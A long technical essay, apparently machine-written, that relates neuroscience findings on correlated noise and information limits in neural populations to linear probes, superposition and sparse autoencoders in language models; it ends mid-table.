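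Differential correlations are easy to miss, since Moreno-Bote and colleagues expect them to be very small and masked by larger, harmless correlations. Suppose that each unit in a layer shifts by 0.1, with otherwise independent noise of variance 1, and that ε = 0.04. The extra correlation between two units is then about 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0004, and distinguishing it from zero for a single pair would take about 25 million inputs. Yet with 4,096 such units, it lowers d′² from 41 to 15.5 and the best accuracy from 99.9% to 97.6%, and no number of units can raise d′² above 25. Averaging over pairs may not reveal these correlations either. If half of the units shift up and half shift down, the differential correlations are positive for pairs that shift together and negative for pairs that shift in opposite directions, so their average is almost exactly zero.

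### Inherited noise

Differential correlations arise when units inherit noise from an earlier stage. If a blurred image makes a 45° edge look like a 47° edge, every neuron that depends on this image responds as it would to 47°, so reading more of these neurons cannot reveal the error. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* applies this to the cortex, which receives its input from far fewer sensory neurons. The larger population cannot hold more information than it receives, so it becomes highly redundant. Kanitscheider, Coen Cagli and Pouget (2015) likewise conclude in *Origin of information-limiting noise correlations* that noise in the sense organs could strongly affect what the cortex represents.

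Noise that arises inside the population can also be indistinguishable from the signal. In standard models of the brain's sense of direction, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the animal turns its head. Any noise that pushes the bump along the ring therefore produces the same activity as a turn. Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, estimated that these neurons share an error of about 8° in mice.

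In a language model, the noise comes from other properties of the input. Suppose an early layer forms a rough estimate of whether a statement is true, and the estimate is too high for statements about history. If thousands of units in a later layer copy the estimate, they all share its error, and a probe that reads only these units has a ceiling. But if one more unit in the layer represents the topic, the probe can use it to subtract the error, as in the two-unit example with geography and history. A ceiling measured on some of a layer's units may therefore not be a ceiling for the whole layer. The error in the blurred image can't be subtracted this way, because no downstream neuron carries information about how the blur changed the image.

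### Does information saturate in the visual cortex?

In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (2021), Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues recorded between 273 and 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of four mice as they watched faint striped patterns drift in one of eight directions. Information about the direction grew in proportion to the number of neurons in the shuffled data, but more slowly in the real data. This difference was hard to see in the percentage of correct decisions, which levels off near 100% in both cases.

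To look for a ceiling, they assumed that each neuron would contribute a constant amount k if there were no differential correlations. Setting I₀ = kN and ε = 1/I∞ in the formula for differential correlations gives

1/I = 1/(kN) + 1/I∞.

A plot of 1/I against 1/N should then be a straight line, with an intercept above zero if the information has a ceiling. The measured points lay almost exactly on straight lines, and the intercept was above zero in every session. From their fits, Kafashan and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of neurons, in a region with hundreds of thousands, would hold 95% of the available information.

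This estimate relies heavily on extrapolation. In the model, reaching 95% of the limit takes 19 times as many neurons as reaching 50%. If 20,000 neurons are needed for 95%, then an average-sized recording of 329 neurons reaches only about 24% of the limit.

Two other groups extrapolated to a ceiling from larger recordings. At Stanford, Oleg Rumyantsev and colleagues recorded about 2,000 neurons in each mouse, according to Neuroscience News' *Misfiring from jittery neurons sets fundamental limit on perception*. They found that correlated noise constrained the visual signal in groups of 800 to 1,300 neurons. The noise was strongest in a direction perpendicular to the signal, where it did no harm. The directions that limited the information had about a tenth as much noise. Bartolo and colleagues recorded up to 800 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two macaques that had to look at a target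 on the left or right. Le and Wei reanalysed these data and found that the recorded neurons gave an average d′ of 6.8. They put the limit between 10.2 and 13.5, well below Bartolo and colleagues' estimate. With Gaussian noise and two equally common alternatives, a d′ of 6.8 means 99.97% accuracy, so a ceiling this high hardly matters for such a decision.

Moosavi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the visual cortex. They used the recordings from five mice mentioned in the previous section, with about 20,000 neurons per animal. The mice saw stripes tilted by between 43° and 47°. For each noise direction, the researchers measured how its contribution to d′² changes when the population grows. Two regularities determine the answer:

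- The noise variance along the i-th strongest direction grows in proportion to N and falls with rank roughly as i^−(1+α). In one mouse, α was 0.164.
- A direction's share of the signal is proportional to its noise variance raised to the power γ. In the same mouse, γ was 1.415.

The squared length of the signal also grows in proportion to N, so N cancels out and the i-th direction contributes an amount proportional to i^−(1+α)(γ−1), which is about i^−0.48 for this mouse. The hundredth direction contributes 11% as much as the strongest, and the ten-thousandth about 1%. A larger population has more directions, and their contributions shrink so slowly that the total grows without limit, as N^0.517. Doubling the number of neurons therefore multiplies the information by 1.43. There would be a ceiling only if the contributions shrank faster than 1/i, which requires γ to exceed (2 + α)/(1 + α), or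 1.859 for this mouse. In all five mice, γ was below the critical value for that mouse, even after a correction for the limited number of trials.

Moosavi and colleagues also explain why earlier studies may have found ceilings on information that do not exist. Rumyantsev and colleagues reduced their data to a few dimensions before measuring the information. When Moosavi and colleagues applied this method to simulated neurons whose information grows without limit, the information appeared to saturate, because the method discards the many weak noise directions that keep adding information.

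Straight-line extrapolation can also produce a false ceiling. Suppose information grows as the square root of N, reaching 10 with 100 neurons and 20 with 400. A straight line through these two points on a plot of 1/I against 1/N implies a ceiling of 30, but information would reach 100 with 10,000 neurons. Kafashan and colleagues' points lay much too close to a straight line for square-root growth from the first neuron onwards. However, a few hundred neurons cannot rule out information that grows almost linearly at first and then more slowly without ever stopping.

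Le and Wei tried to measure the shared noise more directly. They split the recorded neurons in half, decoded the stimulus from each half, and calculated the covariance of the two errors. This covariance includes noise that moves both halves along the signal direction but not noise private to one half. In simulations, the method recovered a 5° error they had added to the stimulus, and it correctly returned about zero when the neurons only became more or less active together. On the same recordings that Moosavi and colleagues used, it gave a small but nonzero shared error of 0.26°. The journal *eLife* judged the evidence for the method's robustness incomplete.

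A positive covariance does not settle the dispute either, because a slowly growing code also produces one. If information grows as N^0.517 and the decoders are unbiased, each half's best linear estimate has 1.43 times the variance of the best estimate from all the neurons. Averaging the two halves' estimates cannot give a lower variance than that best estimate, so the covariance of their errors must be at least 0.57 times its variance at every population size, even though information has no ceiling. As the population grows, the covariance should stay constant if there is a ceiling and shrink towards zero if there is not. In these recordings, Le and Wei's estimate of the covariance declined slightly beyond 5,000 neurons. Their decoder also treated the neurons' noise as independent, so some of the shared error may be noise that a better decoder would remove.

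The disagreement is about the neurons that nobody recorded. Kafashan and colleagues assume that these neurons resemble the recorded ones and that, apart from the differential correlations, each adds the same amount of information. Moosavi and colleagues assume that the two power laws continue to hold, so that larger populations keep adding weak noise directions that carry some of the signal. They are also extrapolating, because they estimated γ from random subsets of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons. These assumptions lead to different predictions. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 neurons would multiply information by about 1.45 if it follows a saturating curve that reaches 95% of its limit at 20,000, but by 3.3 if it grows as N^0.517.

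Information about an image cannot grow indefinitely as neurons are added, because the cortex cannot contain more of it than the eyes supply. Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their theory does not include it. It is still unknown whether the power laws fail at a population smaller than the whole cortex. The recordings firmly establish redundancy, but the evidence that information reaches a ceiling within the visual cortex is much weaker.

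### When redundancy accompanies better decoding

In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) followed two macaques for weeks as the animals learned to distinguish orientations in noisy images, with two tasks per animal. The redundant share of the average neuron's information rose from almost zero at the start of training to about half by the end. Many neuroscientists had expected learning to reduce redundancy, which may look inefficient.

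The real information in the recorded neurons increased with learning in three of the four cases and showed no significant trend in the fourth. Shuffled information rose faster, because individual neurons became more informative about the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that the brain learned to pass information between neurons, so that each came to reflect evidence others had received. In their simulation of this process, the total information in all 256 neurons decreased slightly, but small subsets became more informative. This redundancy helps a decoder that reads only a few units.

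The average noise correlation did not change systematically during training, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the increase in redundancy. When the animals viewed images passively, redundancy among the same neurons did not consistently rise with task performance.

*Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* suggests that some of the noise along the signal direction may come from the brain's changing expectations, which feed back to sensory neurons. If later brain areas can correct for these expectations, the noise need not reduce the information available to them. A probe could make the same correction only if it also read units that represent the expectations.

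The effect of shared noise also depends on how information is measured. Differential correlations always reduce Fisher information, but in a simulation of two neurons, *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* found that sufficiently strong differential correlations increase the mutual information between the stimulus and the response. As the stimulus changes, the average response follows a curve. Mutual information covers the whole range of stimuli, so it includes effects of the curve's bends that Fisher information ignores because it describes only one point at a time.

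The comparison holds each neuron's noise fixed, so stronger correlations also make the joint response less variable overall. In a model of a large population, strong correlations improved the encoding of fine details in an image but worsened the encoding of broad features, which the population already encoded well. For a probe that separates two values of one concept, d′² is still the relevant measure, and higher mutual information about the whole input does not guarantee a better score.

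### Duplicate groups in wide image networks

Artificial networks allow a direct test because researchers can read every unit and change their number. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, trained image classifiers and then switched off all but a random subset of units in the last hidden layer, without retraining the remaining weights. In the widest networks, which had 512 or 1,024 units in this layer, a small fraction of the units was enough to classify the training images almost perfectly. The smallest such subset had about 50 units for a simple handwritten-digit task, 100 for pictures in ten classes, and 200 for pictures in a hundred classes.

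Above this size, each subset behaved like a noisy copy of the whole layer. A linear map could reconstruct the activity of all the units from the subset almost perfectly, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between units. As Doimo and colleagues kept more units, the gap between the test error and its final value shrank as one over the square root of the number kept. The error of an average shrinks at the same rate as independent measurements of the same quantity are added.

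The copies in the wide layer carry redundant signals, and averaging them removes only the noise that is independent across copies. The test error approaches that of a combination of 20 separately trained networks, which is above zero. If an image produces a misleading response in the features that all the copies share, adding another copy does not correct the mistake.

These groups of duplicates appeared only in networks that were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and that reached zero error on the training images. Without weight decay, the errors of the linear reconstruction remained correlated. A network trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied dataset, still misclassified about 8% of its training images even with 8,192 units in its last layer. Half of that layer could not reconstruct the rest, and the network showed no signs of duplicate groups. Language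 models do not predict their training text without error, so the result for small image datasets gives little reason to expect such duplicates in them. The experiment also tested the classifier's own output weights, while a probe would learn new weights for each subset of units and might perform better on the same units.

### Testing for saturation in a language model

None of these experiments measured how a truth probe's accuracy changes with the number of a language model's units it uses. A researcher could measure this by collecting activations for a large set of labelled statements and drawing many random subsets of, say, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 units, then training a probe on each subset with some of the statements and calculating d′² from its scores on the rest. There should be many more training statements than units, because otherwise a poor result for a large subset may reflect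 a lack of data. Repeating the analysis on shuffled activations would show how much of the information is redundant.

Kafashan and colleagues found that the most informative 30% or so of recorded neurons for distinguishing one pair of directions held 90% of the information about that pair, but the same neurons held only about 55% of the information about another pair. A small set of model units chosen for one concept or dataset may likewise work poorly for another. Using random subsets avoids tailoring the curve of information against number of units to one comparison.

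Redundancy depends on the units chosen to describe a layer. Neuroscientists rarely face this complication, since neurons are physical objects. The coordinates of the residual stream are partly arbitrary because the network's layers read and write it through matrices that mix them. An invertible change of coordinates leaves the d′² of the whole layer unchanged, but it can completely change the shuffled information and the curves for subsets. In the example with equal shifts and correlations of 0.1, a rotation can place all the information in one coordinate, proportional to the sum of the units. The noise in the new coordinates is uncorrelated, so shuffling has no effect and the redundancy is zero. Redundancy has a clearer meaning for the hidden units inside a layer than for the residual stream, because each hidden unit has its own nonlinear function.

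Comparing models of different widths is different from adding neurons from the same model. A small model's units are not a subset of a larger model's, so d′² can fall as width increases. Differences in training may also affect the comparison.

Le and Wei's method of splitting the population can also be applied to model activations. Two probes trained on separate random halves of a layer produce two scores for each statement. If the scores rise and fall together among statements with the same label, the halves share noise that resembles the concept signal. The formula for correlated units then gives the gain from combining probes. If five probes each have a d′ of 3 and their scores have a noise correlation of 0.8, averaging them raises d′² from 9 to 10.7 and accuracy from 93.3% to 94.9%. Averaging an unlimited number of such probes would raise accuracy only to 95.3%.

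With a language model, the researcher can also examine the statements on which both halves fail. If most of them concern one topic, a probe trained on more varied statements may learn to correct for the topic. If most are misconceptions the model has learned, the units that encode its estimate of truth will contain the same error, and reading more of those units will not correct it.

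## Interference among many concepts in few dimensions

A layer of a language model has a few thousand dimensions, but text has far more properties. If the layer represents many of them, they have to share its dimensions, and each property present in a text adds noise to the readouts of the others. How much a decoder can recover depends on how many properties are present at once and on what the decoder can compute.

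### Signal and interference

Researchers usually model an activation vector as a sum of feature directions,

h = Σⱼ zⱼaⱼ,

where aⱼ is a fixed direction, normally of length 1, and zⱼ is the value of feature j on the current input. Most values are zero on any one input. A feature can be any property of the text, so a concept variable such as truth may be one of them. The assumption that activations have this form is known as the linear representation hypothesis. It holds at best approximately in trained language models, where some quantities vary along curves instead of straight lines.

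A linear probe for feature i with weights b computes

b·h = zᵢ(b·aᵢ) + Σⱼ zⱼ(b·aⱼ), with the sum over every j other than i.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If the features vary independently, each feature j in the sum adds its variance times (b·aⱼ)² to the variance of the score. Interference is therefore part of the noise covariance Σ and lowers d′² like any other noise.

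If a layer with d dimensions represents no more than d features, their directions can all be perpendicular and a probe can avoid interference. If it represents m features, with m > d, some directions must overlap, and the layer is in superposition. The Welch bound shows that among m directions of length 1, at least one pair has a dot product of size √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))) or more, which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this bound is only 0.016, but many small overlaps can add up.

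A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features on perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, yet two linear readouts separate the features perfectly.

### Two features in one dimension

Even the smallest case of superposition shows how much depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues store two independent features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

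One decoder estimates f₁ as h when h is positive and as 0 otherwise. This function is called a ReLU, and applying it to −h gives f₂. The decoder is wrong only if both features are active, because they then cancel and h is 0. The average squared error for each feature is therefore p². Dividing it by the feature's variance, p(1 − p), and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the variance that the decoder explains:

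R² = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 when each feature is active on one input in ten and 0.99 when each is active on one in a hundred.

A linear decoder has an R² of at most ½, however rare the features are. Its best R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so p cancels. A straight line that rises from h = 0 to h = 1 must fall by the same amount from h = 0 to h = −1, although f₁ is 0 at both h = 0 and h = −1.

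The cap of ½ is an instance of a general limit. Shi and colleagues derive a bound implying that, for m independent features with equal variance in d dimensions, linear readouts explain at most d/m of the variance on average. With a million features and 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 0.4%.

Linear probes can still be accurate despite such a low R², because most only have to detect whether a concept is present. In the example, a probe with its threshold at h = ½ detects f₁ correctly on every input except those where both features are active, so its accuracy is 1 − p². R² is a harsh measure for rare features because their variance is tiny, and even small errors on the many inputs where they are absent outweigh that variance.

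A threshold also fails when h = f₁ + 2f₂. Here h is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a nonlinear decoder can recover both features on every input. But f₁ is present when h is 1 or 3 and absent when h is 0 or 2, so no single threshold separates the two cases. A threshold low enough to detect f₁ on its own also flags every input on which only f₂ is active, so if the features are equally rare, about half of the detections are false. A researcher who tried only linear probes might conclude that the layer barely represents f₁, even though h determines f₁ exactly.

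Superposition sometimes loses information. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) places the colours red, green and blue on three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so white and black have the same vector, and so do a dark red and a medium salmon. No decoder can tell the colours in either pair apart. But if every colour contains at most two of the primaries, each has its own vector. Recovery from superposition depends on this kind of sparsity, where only a few features are active at once.

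### The width that linear readouts need

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector h is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a readout, a fixed weighted sum of the activations, that recovers its value to within an error ε. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs for the readouts to be this accurate on every input where at most k of its m features are active, with values between −1 and 1.

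For nonlinear decoders, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long list of mostly zero numbers from a few measurements. The decoder finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce h. With suitable directions, this recovers every feature exactly.

Linear readouts need a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and order k² log m is enough. In both settings the required width grows only with the logarithm of m, so a layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions. For linear readouts, the required width also grows nearly quadratically with k, the number of features active together. The table gives these growth terms for a million features, using natural logarithms and omitting constants.

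| Growth term | 10 active features | 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for sparse recovery: k log(m/k) | 115 | 921 |
| Necessary for linear readouts: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Enough for linear readouts: k² log m | 1,380 | 138,000 |

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the figures for 100 active features, 920 and 20,000, with a typical layer width of 4,096, which lies between them. The comparison is only suggestive because the figures omit constants that can be large. The lower bound for feature values also requires m to exceed 5k³/ε², which is 20 million for k = 100 and ε = ½.

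The proof that order k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. Each entry of each direction is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin flip, and each feature's direction also serves as its probe. The chance that two directions overlap by more than μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2), and there are about m²/2 pairs. If d is slightly more than (4/μ²) log m, some choice of directions has no pair that overlaps by more than μ. Setting μ = ε/k ensures that k active features can't shift any readout by more than ε. For k = 10, ε = ½ and a million features, this construction needs about 22,000 dimensions, 16 times the growth term in the table.

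The lower bound has to rule out every possible choice of directions and probes. Garg and colleagues put the response of each probe to each feature in an m-by-m table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each probe must respond to its own feature. The table's rank is at most d, since all the responses pass through d dimensions. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature shifts the other's readout by more than ε/k.

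Such pairs form a graph, with a point for each feature and a line between the two members of each pair. Turán's theorem from graph theory implies that this graph has enough lines that at least one probe picks up more than ε/k from each of 2k other features. At least k of these shifts have the same sign. If any k of the features producing those same-sign shifts are fully active and all other features, including the probe's own, are absent, the readout is wrong by more than ε.

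### Adding a bias and an activation function

Most probes and SAE encoders add a constant to the weighted sum and apply a function such as a ReLU or a logistic curve. Garg and colleagues proved that the lower bound remains the same up to a constant factor, as long as the function never decreases as its input increases. Such a function can't reverse the order of the scores, so if its output separates the inputs with a feature from those without it, some threshold on the weighted sum already separated them. This version of the theorem covers features that are either present or absent, and it assumes that k is less than √m.

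The ReLU in the one-dimensional example is consistent with this. It raised R² by removing errors on inputs where f₁ was absent, but a threshold on h detected f₁ equally well without it.

Linear accessibility also affects the network itself, because each unit in the next layer starts from a weighted sum. But a transformer can correct its first estimates over several layers, so it could use features that no single weighted sum can read reliably.

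### Representation vectors and probe vectors

A feature's representation vector aᵢ need not resemble the best probe vector bᵢ for reading it. The probe has to respond to its own feature and be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors themselves can point in similar directions. This is the same distinction as between activation patterns and weights.

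Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each feature has the representation vector cᵢ + 3a\* and the probe vector cᵢ + 3b\*. The directions cᵢ and the shared vectors a\* and b\* are all nearly perpendicular to one another, so a\* and b\* hardly affect the readouts. Yet any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while a feature's representation vector and its own probe vector have a similarity of only 0.1. This requires vectors with a length of about 3. If all the vectors have length 1 and the errors are small, each probe must point almost the same way as its feature's representation vector.

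### Typical inputs need less width

Garg and colleagues' bound covers every combination of k features, including the worst one. On a typical input, interference is smaller because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has standard deviation 1/√d, so k active features with value 1 produce interference with standard deviation of about √(k/d). With 50 active features and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.11, compared with a signal of 1.

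Suppose a decoder reads a million features this way and the interference is Gaussian. With a threshold of 0.5, about three absent features would cross it on each input. With a threshold of 0.6, the decoder would make a mistake on only about 3% of inputs. But activating the 50 features that overlap most with a given probe could raise its score to about 3.2 even when the probe's own feature is absent.

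Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. For one feature, the probability that the interference exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2k). Adding this up over all m features shows that a width of

d = (2k/ε²) log(2m/δ)

keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, if there is no other noise. The width is now linear in k. For k = 10, ε = ½, a million features and a 1% chance of failure, it is about 1,500, compared with 22,000 for the construction that covers every input.

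Vompa's guarantee holds for one fixed set of active features under most random choices of directions. In a trained network, the active features change while the directions stay fixed. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a similar result for this case, assuming features are present or absent at random. If the directions are spread out evenly enough, one weighted sum per feature, with a bias and a ReLU, identifies all the active features with high probability for k up to order d/log m.

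In the worst case, they find a limit of order √d on the number of active features. They calculate it exactly for equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions overlaps equally and as little as possible. If such a frame existed for a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it would allow 32 active features, not far below the 50 in the example with random directions. Quadrupling the width would only about double the worst-case limit, to 65, but it would allow 200 active features on typical inputs for the same amount of interference.

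Random directions are a reasonable model only if training produces something like them. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained small autoencoders to compress 10,000 independent features, with 50 active on average, into layers of different widths. In wide layers, every feature had a direction of about the same length, and a model that assumed random overlaps between directions predicted the reconstruction error well.

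In narrow layers, some features had almost no direction, even though all 10,000 were equally common and equally important to the training objective. The width at which every feature was represented grew as k log(m/k). When some features were more common than others, the common ones were more likely to get a direction. A probe for a rare concept can therefore also fail because the layer does not represent the concept.

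### When interference reinforces the signal

So far the features have been independent, but properties of real text are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value f and share one dimension, with the same direction vector of length 1/√2. Reading the first feature along its direction gives f/2 from the feature itself and f/2 from interference by the second, which add up to the correct value f.

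*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this constructive interference. If the covariance matrix of the features has rank d or less, linear readouts can recover all m features exactly, even though their directions overlap. The cap of d/m on explained variance does not apply here because it assumes independent features.

To study realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia. They then trained autoencoders with a ReLU to compress these lists and reconstruct them. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers penalised large weights during training.

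The penalty favours shared directions because their squared lengths add up to less. If each of m features has its own direction of length 1, the total is m, whereas projecting the data onto its d main directions of variation needs a total of only d. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, and seasonal words lay near the months in which they are common, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas".

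A probe benefits in the same way as long as the correlation holds. Suppose "December" is active in 80% of texts about Christmas and 5% of other texts. The signal direction Δμ for Christmas is then the Christmas direction plus 0.75 times the December direction. A text about Christmas in July lacks the December component, so the probe's score falls. A text about a board meeting in December has that component, so its score is too high.

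Barin-Pacela and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a simulation with three features, two of them active at a time, in a two-dimensional layer. In the training data, the first feature appeared only with the second. Linear probes for the first feature fitted these data well but failed when it appeared with the third, because the boundary they had learned worked only for the combinations seen in training.

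Constructive interference also makes the theorems for typical inputs less reassuring. They rely on feature directions being random or evenly spread, so that interference mostly cancels. If related features have similar directions and tend to be active together, their contributions add up instead. This helps to detect a related concept when it is present but causes false alarms when it is absent.

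### Sparse autoencoders as decoders

An SAE's encoder computes the strengths of all its dictionary entries in a single pass, whereas sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each activation vector. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as a fast approximation to sparse coding and calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and only the second is active, with value 1. The dot products of h with the three directions are 0.6, 1 and 0.28, so a single-pass encoder with no bias would report all three features as active. A bias of −0.6 would remove the false readings for the first and third, but it would also reduce the second from 1 to 0.4.

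Matching pursuit, a simple form of sparse coding, takes the feature with the largest dot product and subtracts its contribution from h. Nothing remains, so the algorithm correctly classifies the other two features as absent.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that one pass through a sparse autoencoder's encoder can't match optimal sparse recovery when two or more features may be active, even with enough dimensions for compressed sensing to succeed. In a ReLU encoder, if two features are both active, the ReLU leaves their positive scores unchanged, including any interference. To recover exact values, each feature's probe must therefore be perpendicular to every other feature's direction. In a layer with d dimensions, this is possible for at most d features, but the layer has more.

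The theorem proves that a gap exists but not that it is large in practice. Vompa compared a standard SAE with two versions that refine their estimates step by step, using activations from the language model Qwen3-4B on simple stories. Replacing the activations with the standard SAE's reconstruction increased the model's prediction loss by 0.100. A version based on matching pursuit reduced this increase to 0.041 with 32 steps. Vompa's own method, which updates all the estimates together at each step, made almost no difference with 4 steps and raised it to 0.132 with 16.

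On activations from the image model CLIP, both methods raised the explained variance from 70% to about 76%. Vompa attributes the difference to the language model having a few very large feature values, which matching pursuit removes first. So more computation per input helps only if the procedure suits the data.

### When the dictionary is wrong

A better encoder can't compensate for wrong feature directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on simulated activations with known features. The task was to tell whether one feature's value was above ½ on inputs with new combinations of features. An iterative sparse-coding algorithm that had the true directions was right about 97% of the time, with up to 10,000 features. With an SAE's learned directions instead, the same algorithm did little better than the SAE's own encoder. Extra training data did not close the gap.

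Learning the directions with classical sparse coding worked better for up to 500 features. It reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With thousands of features, this method also learned poor directions and did worse than the probe. The true directions were enough to solve these tasks, so superposition itself did not cause the failures.

Correlated features can mislead an SAE even without superposition. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) simulated five features with perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were active per input, and one feature was positively correlated with the other four. When the SAE could use an average of two dictionary entries per input, it learned all five directions correctly.

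Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the average to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct solution, but training moved it away. The entries for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's direction, or a negative part of it when the correlation was negative. An SAE for a language model could similarly acquire an entry for French poetry that also responds negatively to Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together.

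The training objective rewards these errors. In a larger simulation with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed the SAE only 5 entries per input. The trained SAE had a mean squared reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. When there are too few entries, each one reconstructs more of the input if it includes some of the features that usually occur with its own. Researchers who choose the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct one.

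Allowing too many entries also mixed features, though many entries stayed correct. An SAE that began with too few entries did not fully recover when the number later rose to the correct value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few. They propose estimating the right number by finding the one that makes the dictionary directions overlap least on average. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, this estimate agreed with the setting that performed best on labelled classification tasks.

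### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Researchers can test an SAE on a labelled concept by training a classifier on the SAE's dictionary strengths. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a common version, which selects the k entries whose average strengths differ most between positive and negative examples and fits a linear probe to them. The encoder can't add information about the concept, but it could make the concept easier for a linear probe to decode.

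In practice, SAE probes have had little or no advantage over probes that read the activations directly. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two in 2025 on the language models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. SAE probes that pooled information from several tokens seemed to have an advantage, but according to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), it shrank when the comparison included direct probes that pooled tokens by attention. The survey adds that positive results in other studies need not conflict with this, because those studies used different pooling, classifiers and baselines.

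Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a similar test on eight text-classification tasks. On the small model Pythia-70M, probes on SAE strengths and probes on the activations both averaged 92.2%, and classical sparse coding averaged 92.4%. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE averaged 94.6%, the linear probe 95.6% and sparse coding 95.8%. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six. These differences are small. The test also used familiar kinds of text, so it did not show how the methods handle new combinations of concepts, where they differed most in the simulations.

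Labels for natural text can be ambiguous, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has missed a feature or the label is wrong. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic activations whose features are known exactly. On the 4,096 most common features, linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. Since supervised linear probes could read these features, the limits on linear readouts can't explain the SAE's lower score.

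A linear probe, however, can combine evidence from the whole layer, while researchers usually hope to find a concept in a single SAE entry. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether a physics model's estimate of a particle's direction would be inaccurate, ranking an inaccurate case above an accurate one 92.5% of the time. No single SAE entry passed the study's validation tests for the same property, but several entries together may still carry the information.

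## Probes that do not match the code they read

A linear probe reaches the limit d′² = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ only if its weights account for the noise covariance Σ and new inputs resemble its training inputs. Neuroscientists call a decoder mismatched if it relies on a wrong or simplified model of how activity depends on the concept. A probe can be mismatched because it uses the wrong noise model, has the wrong form of readout, or has weights fitted to the wrong inputs.

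### Ignoring the noise covariance

The simplest probe uses the signal direction itself as its weights, w = Δμ. This mean-difference probe needs only two average activation vectors, whereas the best linear readout, Σ⁻¹Δμ, also needs millions of covariance entries for a typical layer of a language model. The probe's average scores for true and false cases differ by ΔμᵀΔμ, and its score has variance ΔμᵀΣΔμ, so its squared separation is

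(ΔμᵀΔμ)² / (ΔμᵀΣΔμ).

For the earlier pair of units with Δμ = (1, 0) and a noise correlation of 0.8, the mean-difference probe has a d′² of 1, which is 36% of the best readout's 2.78. Its accuracy is 69% instead of 80%. The probe gives no weight to the second unit, which carries no signal, so it cannot use that unit to cancel noise.

The loss depends on how unequal the noise is across the directions that carry the signal. If the noise variance is the same in all of them, the mean-difference probe loses nothing. If the largest variance is r times the smallest, the probe keeps at least 4r/(1 + r)² of d′², by a standard inequality. In this example the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, so r = 9 and the minimum is 36%. The pair keeps only this minimum, so its loss is the largest possible for r = 9. With r = 100, the minimum falls to about 4%.

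Correlations can greatly change how much information is present even when a probe loses little by ignoring them, and the reverse can also happen. The table gives d′² for pairs of units with variance 1.

| Shifts Δμ | Correlation | If noise were independent | Best probe | Mean-difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
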